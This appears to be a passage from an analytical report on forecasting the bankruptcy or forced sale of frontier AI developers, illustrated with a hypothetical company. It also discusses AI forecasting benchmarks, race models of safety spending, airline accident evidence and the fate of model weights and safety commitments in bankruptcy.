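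The scenario forecast that OpenBrain's revenue would reach an annual rate of $18 billion by the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. For 2026, it forecast revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. OpenAI hasn't reached either figure. Anthropic has far exceeded the revenue forecast, with an annual rate of $81 billion, but was worth only about $1.5 trillion at its offer price. The company meeting the revenue forecast therefore changed from OpenAI to Anthropic, which the scenario couldn't represent because it had one permanent leader.

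The assumption of a single leader could still prove right. FutureSearch thinks the company whose AI speeds up its own research most will pull ahead, and *AI 2027* places most of that speedup in 2027. But the *AI 2027* team does not treat a single leader as inevitable. In July 2026 it proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040 and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

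### Would it have been better to assume that nothing changes?

The simplest forecast is that today's leader will still lead at the deadline. DeFi Rate lists Polymarket's winner for each of the 15 months from August 2025 to October 2026: Google for the first six, Anthropic for the next eight, and Google for the last one. The last row of the table compares only OpenAI and Anthropic, on the assumption that Anthropic stays ahead through December.

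| Forecast | Time ahead | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| The same company tops Arena | One month | 12 of 14 |
| The same company tops Arena | Three months | 8 of 12 |
| The same company tops Arena | Six months | 2 of 9 |
| The same company has the higher run rate at the end of the year | One year | 2 of 3, from the end of 2023 |

Predicting that Arena's leader would stay the same worked well over one month but very badly over six. The leader kept its place in only two of nine six-month periods. These rates are rough because the periods overlap and contain only two changes of leader, but they suggest that traders put too much trust in the current leader over long periods. The June price of 67% for Anthropic to lead at the end of the year looks high against that record, although traders in June could not yet see all nine periods.

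It was much easier to predict which companies would be in the leading group. Every month-end winner in DeFi Rate's list was one of the five "finalists" that Sequoia had named for 2025. Even Sequoia's list is now partly out of date, because Meta has fallen behind and xAI has become part of SpaceX.

Epoch AI's method predicted revenue better than assuming no change. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue run rate was more than twice Anthropic's, but at their recent growth rates Anthropic would have caught up in less than nine months.

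## How should a forecast of an AI company's survival be built and tested?

Epoch AI needed only two growth rates to forecast when Anthropic would overtake OpenAI. Survival is harder to extrapolate, because a developer can look healthy for years and then run short of cash soon after one failed funding round. A forecaster has to combine several weaker kinds of evidence, in this order:

1. Choose the outcome and the deadline.
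2. Write the resolution criteria.
3. Find the failure rates of several reference classes.
4. Adjust for facts about the company.
5. Split the question into steps and estimate each one.
6. Compare the result with market prices.
7. Record the forecast with its date and reasons.

Halyard is a hypothetical frontier AI developer. On January 1, 2027, it has $30 billion in cash and burns $5 billion a quarter, which gives it a runway of 18 months. It has almost no debt, but it has signed $120 billion of contracts for computing capacity. Its two largest suppliers own shares in it.

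### Rules and a first estimate

The forecast covers two years and has three outcomes. Whichever of the first two happens first settles it.

| Outcome | Rule |
|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | Halyard seeks court protection from creditors, or a court appoints someone to wind it up |
| Forced sale | With under three months of cash left, Halyard signs a deal giving another company most of its votes or assets |
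| Continued independence | Neither happens by December 31, 2028 |

A deal like Microsoft's with Inflection would count as continued independence unless a separate question covers it. To keep the arithmetic short, the example ignores the chance that a richer company buys Halyard while Halyard still has enough cash. A real forecast would need a fourth outcome for that.

The reference classes give very different starting points. Over two years, about 2% of listed American companies fail and 7% of B-rated borrowers default, while the builders of fibre networks went bankrupt at a rate equivalent to 33%. Halyard is most like the B-rated group, because it can pay its bills now but would struggle in a bad market. If nearly 60% of B-rated borrowers' defaults are distressed exchanges, the share among all defaults in 2024, then at most 3% of these borrowers go bankrupt within two years.

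The next step is to consider facts about the company, some of which lower the risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was spending almost $100 billion on backup data-centre capacity, some of which a company in trouble might be able to give up. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* notes that even a model that loses money can help a developer raise more money, because it demonstrates progress. Dependence on new investors raises the risk, and credit lines don't reduce it much. Sacra puts OpenAI's available credit at about $4.7 billion, which would cover roughly one month of the average cash burn OpenAI expects through 2030.

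Nobody has measured how much such facts change the risk of failure, so the adjustment should be modest. Halyard depends on new investors more than most borrowers do, which might justify raising the estimate of its bankruptcy risk from 3% to 5%.

### What has to go wrong

Splitting bankruptcy into four steps gives a separate estimate. The inputs below are illustrative. A forecaster who expects money for AI to stay plentiful would use the low set, and one who expects it to become scarce would use the high set. "Ordinary investors" are those with no other business reason to keep Halyard alive.

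| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Halyard needs new money | 80% | 95% |
| Ordinary investors refuse | 10% | 35% |
| Spending cuts and renegotiated contracts do not suffice | 30% | 60% |
| No partner, buyer or government steps in | 10% | 40% |
| **Bankruptcy (all four multiplied)** | **0.24%** | **8.0%** |

Each probability is conditional on the steps above it having happened, which is easy to forget. Halyard's suppliers would almost certainly help if it needed money today, but they would face that decision only after other investors had refused and spending cuts had failed, probably in a slump that had hurt the suppliers too. Lucent stopped lending to Winstar in such a slump.

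The chance of a government rescue also depends on the company. The Algorithmic Bridge summarises a Wall Street Journal argument that the US government might have to rescue OpenAI, which has deals worth over $1 trillion with about half of the ten largest listed American companies. A smaller developer couldn't count on being rescued.

Suppose the chance that a rescuer takes control of Halyard is 50% in the low set and 70% in the high set. In the high set, Halyard has a 20% chance of reaching the last step. It goes bankrupt in 40% of those cases, or 8.0% overall. A rescuer appears in the other 60%, or 12% overall, and takes control in 70% of those, so the risk of a forced sale is 8.4%.

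| Outcome by the end of 2028 | Low | High | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 0.2% | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| Forced sale | 1.1% | 8.4% | 4.7% |
| Continued independence | 98.7% | 83.6% | 91.2% |

The last column gives the two views equal weight. Averaging the inputs before multiplying them would give a bankruptcy risk of only 2.2%, which is too low because the bad values tend to occur together. When ordinary investors have no money for AI, partners are probably short of it too.

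The low set looks too optimistic. It puts Halyard's bankruptcy risk at about a ninth of the failure rate of ordinary listed companies, most of which don't need outside funding within 18 months. Multiplying several modest probabilities easily produces figures this low. The four steps also leave out other routes to bankruptcy, such as fraud, a ruinous court judgment, or a lender seizing the company's cash, as happened at Builder.ai. Adding half a percentage point for these would triple the low estimate and hardly change the high one.

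### Which estimate matters most

The next table starts from the low set and raises one input at a time to its high value.

| Input changed | Bankruptcy | Bankruptcy or forced sale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24% | 1.3% |
| Needs new money: 80% to 95% | 0.29% | 1.6% |
| Investors refuse: 10% to 35% | 0.84% | 4.6% |
| Cuts do not suffice: 30% to 60% | 0.48% | 2.6% |
| Nobody steps in: 10% to 40% | 0.96% | 1.7% |
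| Rescuer takes control: 50% to 70% | 0.24% | 1.8% |

Halyard's risk of bankruptcy depends most on the chance of a rescue. Whether ordinary investors are willing to put in money matters far more than anything else to whether the company stays independent. Most published warnings rely on the runway calculation, which affects only whether Halyard needs new money, the factor with the least effect on its bankruptcy risk.

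This ranking would change for a company close to breaking even. The probability that it will need new money could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 80%, depending on its revenue. The forecasters in the survey that Epoch AI analysed underestimated AI revenue by almost half.

### Comparing with the market and keeping a record

A contract on Halyard's bankruptcy could trade at 10 cents without contradicting an estimate of 4%. If the contract settles in two years and cash earns 5% interest a year, a trader who believes the probability is 4% has no reason to trade at any price from about 4 to 13 cents. A price of 25 cents in a busy market would be a good reason to look for something the forecast missed.

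Trading volume matters over this period. Asterisk (2026) published an analysis of Kalshi and Polymarket by the head of FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate, but shorter markets showed no significant relationship. The thinly traded contract on OpenAI's bankruptcy therefore deserves little weight.

The record of a forecast should include the probabilities, the inputs behind them and the resolution criteria, and later versions should not overwrite it. Few forecasters make their revisions as easy to see as FutureSearch, which keeps a dated list of changes to its OpenAI forecasts. Its median date for OpenAI's first day of trading was March 25, 2027 in the June 2026 version. That date moved to July 15, 2027 in the July version, to March 15, 2028 in the October version and to October 20, 2027 in the November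 version.

Even so, the record is inconsistent in places. From July to October, the page showed July's numbers, but links to two of the underlying forecasts still led to June's versions. FutureSearch also says that its forecast that OpenAI's share of business spending on AI will fall below 25% has moved closer to a coin flip, but gives it a probability of 14%. Someone scoring the forecast in 2027 would have to decide whether to use the description or the stated probability.

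### Why several developers may fail together

Anyone who depends on the whole industry also needs to know how likely it is that several developers fail at once. Das, Duffie and colleagues (2007), in *Common Failings*, give three reasons why company defaults cluster in time, and all three could apply to AI developers:

- **Shared conditions.** Interest rates or investors' mood can hurt many companies at once. AI developers also share backers and suppliers. Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft all took part in OpenAI's March 2026 round, and Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic.
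- **Contagion.** One company's failure can directly cause another's. If OpenAI stopped paying Oracle, Oracle might have to cut back on data centres that other developers use.
- **Learning.** A failure can reveal a problem that others may share, as the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom did. If one developer's run-rate revenue turned out to be false, investors would doubt the others' figures.

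Das and colleagues studied 2,770 American companies from 1979 to 2004, of which 495 defaulted. The defaults were more clustered than the companies' finances, interest rates and the stock market could explain. *Corporate bond defaults are consistent with conditional independence* disputes this after modifying their tests. Conditional independence means that once the shared conditions are known, one company's default doesn't help predict another's. *Modeling portfolio loss distribution under infectious defaults and immunization* (2025) reviews later work that found strong evidence of contagion. Although the cause of the clustering is disputed, both sides accept that shared conditions make companies default together.

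Forecasters can't observe all of those conditions. *Frailty Correlated Default* (Duffie, Eckner and colleagues, 2009) estimated that a hidden common factor made the average default rate at least twice as high in bad periods as in good ones. Of 1,813 companies active at the start of 1998, 195 defaulted within five years. Under a model without the hidden factor, that many defaults would have had almost no chance of occurring, but the number was within the 95% limit of 216 from the model that included it.

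#### Two failures among five developers

Suppose that five developers each have a 10% risk of failing within two years. If their fates are independent, the chance that two or more fail is:

1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 8.1%

A standard way to add dependence, which *Copula-Based Factor Model for Credit Risk Analysis* (2020) describes, gives each company a financial health score with a shared part and a part of its own:

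U = √ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × ε

Z is the state of the market, ε is the company's own luck, and ρ is the correlation between any two companies' scores. Z and ε each follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A company fails if its score U falls below −1.28, which happens 10% of the time. Das and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.2 for the correlation between companies in the same industry. At that value of ρ, each company's risk of failure is 7.6% in an average market (Z = 0) and 33% in a very bad one (Z = −2).

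AI developers' risks of failure may be more closely linked than that. The last column of the table is based on a 20% chance of a funding crash. Each developer has a 42% risk of failing if there is a crash and a 2% risk if there isn't. Each developer's overall risk is still 10% (0.20 × 42% + 0.80 × 2%).

| Failures among five developers | Independent | Typical correlation within an industry | Funding crash |
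|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 63.6% | 73.6% |
| One | 32.8% | 25.8% | 12.1% |
| Two or more | 8.1% | 10.6% | 14.2% |
| Three or more | 0.9% | 2.5% | 7.1% |

The expected number of failures is 0.5 in every column, but the possibility of a funding crash makes three or more failures about eight times as likely as if developers failed independently. It also makes a period with no failures more likely, so a few years without one are weak evidence that the industry is safe. Once one developer has failed, each other developer's risk rises from 10% to 17% with the typical correlation and to 36% with the possible crash.

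However, a developer that fails through its own mistakes could help its rivals survive, because its customers, staff and chips become available to them.

### How long would it take to prove a forecaster right?

Suppose one forecaster says that frontier developers have a 3% risk of failing each year, and another says 10%. The difference matters a great deal to Halyard's suppliers, but it would take a long record of outcomes to tell which forecaster is right.

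The calculation counts company-years, each of which is one company observed for one year. Suppose a test should wrongly reject the 3% forecast at most 5% of the time, and should detect a true rate of 10% at least 80% of the time. The usual approximation is:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.03 × 0.97) + 0.842 × √(0.10 × 0.90)) / (0.10 − 0.03)]² = 58

The approximation is slightly too low for events this rare. An exact calculation gives 66 company-years, and five or more failures would count as evidence for the higher rate. Over those company-years, the 3% forecaster would expect two failures and the 10% forecaster between six and seven.

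Tracking five developers would take 13 years to yield 66 company-years of data. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have together operated for about ten company-years since 2023 without a bankruptcy. That record is only about twice as likely if the annual bankruptcy rate is 3% as it is if the rate is 10%.

Correlated outcomes make the wait longer, because five companies in the same market provide less information than five independent ones. A common correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of companies observed together and r is the correlation between their outcomes. In the example above, r is about 0.08 with the typical correlation and 0.28 with the funding crash. Applying the correction to annual outcomes gives a rough estimate of 17 or 28 years instead of 13, by which time the companies would have little in common with today's.

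Researchers in other fields have waited decades to score forecasts. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) scores forecasts of changes in national borders and of countries acquiring nuclear weapons, which are also rare events. The questions date from 1988 and 1997, and some could not be fully settled until 2022.

### Questions that settle sooner

Forecasters can get feedback faster by also predicting the events that lead to failure. For Halyard, these might include:

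- Will it raise at least $10 billion from new shares by December 31, 2027?
- Will it pledge its chips or its technology as security for a loan by then?
- Will it dismiss more than 10% of its staff within a single quarter?

Metaculus already asks such questions. Its spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasters included a question on whether OpenAI would file a registration statement for a stock-market listing before March 15.

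An intermediate question is most useful if the forecaster says in advance how each answer would change the main forecast. If Halyard needs money and ordinary investors refuse, only the last two steps to bankruptcy remain, and the risk rises from 0.2–8% to 3–24%. Layoffs are harder to interpret because they can signal trouble but also reduce spending, as Amazon's did in 2001. Skill at predicting funding rounds and layoffs is therefore only indirect evidence of skill at predicting failure.

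Another remedy is to forecast more companies. Tracking 40 AI companies, including chip designers and makers of AI applications, would provide 66 company-years of data in about 20 months. But small companies fail for different reasons than frontier developers, and a single funding crash could still determine most of the results.

Conditional forecasts, such as Halyard's risk of failure if it raises less than $10 billion by the end of 2027, separate a forecaster's view of the company from their view of the market. But many of them are never scored. Asterisk reports that potential users have not adopted conditional forecasts, and that technical barriers discourage forecasters from making them.

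Publishing regular updates also produces more forecasts to score. But twenty-four monthly updates about one company all concern a single outcome, so they can't replace forecasts about more companies.

### Which habits make forecasts more accurate

The best evidence on forecasting practice comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to take a course of up to an hour on probability, base rates and common biases. In each of the four years, the trained participants' Brier scores were 6% to 12% better than those of untrained participants. Trained forecasters also did better when they said they had used comparable past cases, though this doesn't show that using them caused the improvement.

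AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* ranks the habits and traits that correlated with accuracy. A good record in the same field ranks first, followed by making more predictions on the same question, taking more time to think, and then working in teams. Splitting a question into parts ranks near the bottom, which is a reason to trust Halyard's four-step estimate only as far as it agrees with the reference classes. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) likewise found that thinking for longer and updating beliefs more frequently both predicted accuracy.

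Similar habits seem to help AI forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a collection of 11 Metaculus analyses, reports a survey of people who entered AI systems in the platform's autumn 2025 tournament. Of the top 15 prize winners, 40% had their systems calculate base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the bottom half. About a third of the winners looked up similar questions that had already been settled, and none of the other respondents did. Only 39 people answered, and the survey covered many habits, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

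Combining forecasts helps if the forecasters are good. In the summer of 2026, a team of the ten best AI systems almost matched Metaculus's professional forecasters, but a team of all 274 systems did much worse (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Averaging three or four careful, independent estimates of a company's chance of survival is probably better than polling hundreds of readers.

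Many of the prize-winning systems keep their probabilities within fixed limits, which protects them from a disastrous score after a mistake. These limits could backfire in forecasts of an AI company's survival. If the lower limit were 3%, a system could not distinguish a company with a 0.2% risk of bankruptcy from one with a 3% risk.

### Can AI make these forecasts?

AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on short-range questions. Metaculus compares a team of its ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI systems on the same questions, and hides the professionals' answers from the AI systems. In this comparison, a score below zero means the professionals did better.

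| Tournament | AI team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference was far too small to distinguish from chance, though the top four individual forecasters were still human. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August in another Metaculus contest, open to people and AI.

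The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar conclusion from a separate test in July 2026. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, who are people with an exceptional forecasting record, and one ranked higher than them on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

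Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench's human forecasts date from 2024, so comparing them with AI forecasts depends on a statistical adjustment between different sets of questions. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to the Metaculus tournaments, where people and AI answered the same questions at the same time.

Some AI systems also do well by copying market prices. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* cites a finding by ForecastBench's researchers that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. In August 2026, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the forecasters on ForecastBench with the prices they had been given. After allowing for the number of forecasters tested, none of them, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten the price. Copying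 would work badly for Halyard because a thinly traded bankruptcy contract has no good price to copy.

None of these tests shows that AI can predict which companies will fail within two years. Metaculus's tournament questions settle within months, and most of the ForecastBench questions settled so far also had short deadlines. AI systems are better suited to the intermediate questions, where they could update their forecasts for forty companies every day at little cost. People should still write the resolution criteria, because in Good Judgment's trials AI systems wrote ambiguous rules and assumed they could use data that nobody publishes. A private developer's monthly cash balance is often unpublished.

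## Why do company failures and industry structure matter for planning against AI risks?

A forecast of Halyard's survival is useful for planning against AI risks only if it would change what someone does. The number of rivals affects how much time a developer thinks it can spend on testing, and a developer short of cash may test less. If a developer goes bankrupt, its most capable model may pass to a buyer who never promised to handle it carefully. A large enough failure could also hurt lenders and governments.

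### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the standard model of how competition could make AI less safe. In it, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

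A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases the lower safety level costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

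s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ = 2 and e = 1. At these values, two competing teams take full precautions, while five competing teams choose a safety level of 0.4 and face a 60% risk of disaster.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
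| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, it is dangerous for teams to know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak skimps on safety to have a chance of winning, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind does the same to stay ahead.

More teams usually mean more risk, but adding teams can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

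In the model's no-information case, the risk would fall from 60% to 50% if one of five teams went bankrupt. Someone who trusted the model might therefore welcome a developer's failure.

### Why later models reach different conclusions

The model assumes a race with a single finish line. A critique in Lawfare argues that AI competition has no finish line, and that rivals copy advances so quickly that a developer racing ahead can also speed up its rivals. Without a decisive prize for finishing first, a team has less reason to sacrifice safety for a small lead.

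Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allow for luck in a race between two states:

P(state 1 wins) = e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), k is a state's capability minus its safety level, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A state that leads by 0.5 has a 62% chance of winning if m is 1 and a 99% chance if m is 10. When two states learn each other's capabilities, they may become more careful about safety if the gap is wide and less careful if it is narrow. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless small leads are highly decisive. Their historical example is the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein later said he "would have done nothing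 for the bomb" had he known Germany would fail to build one.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, more companies means more spending on speed and a higher chance that the first human-level AI causes a catastrophe. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though each expects to lose more than it gains. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the researchers work, that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win.

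The effect of funding depends on the same critical number. Extra money makes each company safer if the number of companies is below it, because they spend part of the money on safety, but more dangerous if the number is above it. A funding crash could therefore raise or lower the risk per company, depending on how many were left, and nobody knows whether the industry is now above or below the critical number.

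Competition can also make companies too slow to release models. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, consider two companies that can release a model now or test it privately first. Each wants to gain market share by releasing early, but would also like its rival to release first and reveal any danger. If private testing is imprecise and the two models are likely to share flaws, both companies may wait too long.

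Companies may even slow down without an agreement. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to limit the pace of frontier AI development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon expressed support. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies would slow down out of self-interest. Suppose profits grow by 20% a year if both race, and safety research advances half as fast as the companies can advance AI. If developing AI beyond the level that safety research supports brings a constant yearly risk of disaster, keeping pace with safety research together is worth more to the companies than racing once that risk exceeds (1 − 0.5) × 20%, or 10%. But racing can remain an equilibrium even when the risk is above 10%, because each company may expect the other to race.

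Pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their internal models, because one could build a large lead before its rival noticed. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found that if companies have too little trust in each other's rationality, every equilibrium ends in disaster. A company close to bankruptcy might be especially hard to trust, because it has less to lose.

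Evidence on how people behave in such races is thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired players chose repeatedly between safe development and faster, unsafe development. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make players more cautious, but raising it from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. In a later exploratory analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.9 times as high after an opponent's unsafe choice. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though that result was statistically weaker. Players' unsafe choices endangered only their own winnings, so the experiment can't show how people treat risks to everyone else.

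### The dangers of a single developer

A dominant developer could wait without losing its lead, and regulators would have only one company to inspect. But customers couldn't switch to a rival with a safer product, and a flaw in the developer's model could disrupt hospitals, banks and governments at the same time. Its managers would also hold a great deal of power.

Nor would a monopolist necessarily choose the right release date. In the model of Choi and colleagues, its incentives match society's only when

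harm to others / company's own liability = benefit to customers / company's profit

If a disaster would cost others $99 billion and the company $1 billion, the benefit to customers would have to be 99 times the profit. If it were only ten times the profit, the company would be too eager to release.

The case for fewer developers is therefore strongest if the main danger is racing, and weak if it is unaccountable power or a shared flaw. Planners who don't know which of these dangers is greatest have no good reason to favor a monopoly or welcome every bankruptcy.

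### Do companies short of money cut safety?

A company can't pay for more damage than it is worth, so financial trouble weakens its reasons to be careful. Suppose an AI company, Halyard, could earn an extra $500 million by releasing a model three months early, at a 1% risk of an accident that would cost the public $100 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, twice the extra earnings, so waiting is better for society. If Halyard is worth $150 billion and would have to pay for the damage, waiting is better for its shareholders too. If it is worth only $2 billion, its shareholders can lose at most $2 billion. Their expected loss is then $20 million, so they gain by releasing early.

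*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) proposes mandatory insurance against catastrophes caused by frontier AI, partly because the pressure to survive distorts start-ups' choices even when their valuations are high. An insurer that expected $1 billion of damage would charge at least that much, so even a nearly worthless Halyard would have a reason to wait. But the insurer would have to estimate the 1% risk, and no frontier developer has a long accident record on which to base an estimate.

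#### Evidence from AI developers

The known cases point more clearly to competition than to a shortage of cash, because rich developers behaved much like cash-hungry ones. In April 2025, just after OpenAI completed a record funding round, the Financial Times reported that the company was giving some testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Google, which is very profitable, released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March, weeks before publishing the usual safety documentation. xAI did the same with Grok 4 in July, while it was using up cash quickly.

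The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a competitive pressure on AI companies, which may lose customers to less careful rivals if they delay a release for more testing. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote into its own rules that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

A frontier developer desperate for money might plausibly cut corners on safety, but this hypothesis is untested. Developers that have been in real distress provide little evidence, because Stability and Inflection did not have the most capable models when they ran into trouble, and outsiders can rarely see how much a private company spends on safety.

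#### Evidence from airlines

Airlines are a better-studied case because investigators record their accidents. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) examined 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable ones tended to have more accidents, particularly if they were small or midsize. Rose compared accidents with the previous year's profits, so the cost of an accident couldn't explain the low profit. Earlier studies had found little connection, but accidents are rare and those studies had much less data. The average airline in Rose's sample had 1.3 accidents a year, and most accidents weren't fatal.

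Later studies disagree about the pattern. *Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives* covers 372 airlines in 70 countries from 1990 to 2016 and likewise finds fewer accidents at profitable ones. But *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, from BYU News, reports that 133 American airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% by which an airline beat or missed its profit goal, its likelihood of an accident was 7% lower. If the same is true of AI, a developer about to narrowly miss a revenue target may deserve more attention than one in open crisis.

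None of these studies proves that a lack of money causes accidents, since bad management could cause both. Money troubles could affect safety more at AI developers than at airlines, because airlines must meet legal safety standards, while much of what AI developers do about safety is voluntary.

American aviation officials already treat financial trouble as a warning sign. In December 2005 a Chalk's Ocean Airways seaplane lost its right wing after takeoff from Miami, and all 20 people aboard died. The airline had failed to repair fatigue cracks properly. *Oversight of Air Carriers Experiencing Financial Difficulty* (2008), by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, describes how officials monitor airlines' finances. A new airline must prove that it can pay its start-up costs and three months of operating expenses. Safety inspectors can see airlines' credit scores, and their handbook lists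 staff turnover, unpaid bills and bankruptcy filings as signs to look for, any of which may justify closer inspection.

The system failed at Chalk's even though officials had several warnings. An analyst who reviewed the airline's finances learned that it had repeatedly cancelled flights for maintenance, but postponed a decision after talking to the safety inspector and hearing that someone might buy the company. An AI regulator could cheaply copy the idea behind this system by asking for more frequent safety reports from any developer with less than, say, 12 months of cash left, but it would also need inspectors who acted on those reports.

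### What happens to a model in bankruptcy

No court has yet handled a frontier developer's bankruptcy, so what follows applies general American law. The company's managers would usually stay in charge at first. With a judge's approval, they could reorganise the business or sell its assets to pay creditors.

| | What would probably happen | Would it bind a buyer? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The company sells them, or a lender with a claim on them takes them | Existing licences may continue |
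| User data | A sale must respect the privacy policy or pass a court review | Usually, to the privacy terms of the sale |
| Staff | They can leave at any time | Not applicable |
| Voluntary safety policy | It stays with the old company | Only if the buyer adopts it |
| Contract with an outside evaluator | The company keeps, transfers or ends it | Only if the buyer takes it over |
| Duties under safety law | They continue | Yes, if the law covers the buyer |

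A bankrupt AI company's most valuable asset is probably its model weights, the numbers produced by training that make a model work. A buyer or a thief can copy them in hours, so the weeks around a bankruptcy are risky if security staff are leaving. Companies that already hold a licence to a model may also be able to keep using it after the bankruptcy. For example, OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with Microsoft gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models until 2032.

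A foreign buyer would face a separate national security review. The American battery maker A123 went bankrupt in 2012, and the Chinese company Wanxiang bought most of it for about $257 million after the US government reviewed the sale. A123's military business went to an American buyer.

User data has more protection than the models do, partly because of a dot-com failure. In 2000 the bankrupt toy shop Toysmart tried to sell its customer list after promising never to share it. Regulators objected, and a Disney subsidiary paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed. Congress later restricted such sales. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, the court appointed an ombudsman to examine the sale of data on about 15 million customers, and the winning bidder promised to honour the existing privacy policy.

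Safety promises have no such protection. A developer's published policy on dangerous capabilities is usually not a contract, so a buyer of the weights could ignore it. A nonprofit or trust that controlled the developer through shares would have no power over assets that someone else had bought. A buyer of the whole company would inherit its contracts but could change its policies.

The same problem affects the most important new checks on developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR and three other evaluators. Each agreement is with a specific developer, which could end it in bankruptcy. The evaluator would then have a claim for money but would not regain its access.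 A clause requiring any buyer to accept the agreement would help in an ordinary sale, but a bankruptcy judge might not enforce it.

Laws are more durable. General Motors sold its main business to a new, government-backed company in 2009, and a court order shielded the buyer from many claims over older cars. The new company still accepted the legal duty to recall unsafe ones. In 2014 it recalled millions of cars over an ignition defect that it later linked to 124 deaths. In 2016 an appeals court let some owners sue despite the order because nobody had told them about the defect before the sale. The Supreme Court also ruled in 1986 that a bankrupt company couldn't abandon toxic waste in breach of safety laws.

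When a failed AI company sells its models, safety laws may not cover the buyer. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it applies to companies that train frontier models, so it might not cover a buyer that only runs one.

### Wider damage and the case for a rescue

Financial authorities began warning about AI in 2025. That December, the Bank of England said American share prices were close to their most stretched since the dot-com bubble. It cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half the money coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. It also warned that links between AI companies could increase lenders' losses if share prices fell.

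The International Monetary Fund (IMF) was less worried at first. In October 2025 its chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said a crash was possible but unlikely to cause a financial crisis, because companies were not funding the boom with debt. In January 2026 the IMF estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, together with tighter credit, would lower global growth that year by 0.4 percentage points from the 3.3% it otherwise expected.

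Gourinchas's reassurance has weakened since then because developers and their suppliers have taken on more obligations. Zitron describes one of these, Nvidia's guarantee on a planned data centre in Ohio that OpenAI has agreed to rent for 20 years. If OpenAI abandoned the lease and the owner could find no other tenant, the owner would try to sell the site, and Nvidia would cover any loss in value, up to $105 billion for the first phase. The guarantee covers only finished buildings. Nvidia would be most likely to have to pay in a general crash, when it could least afford to, like Lucent in 2001.

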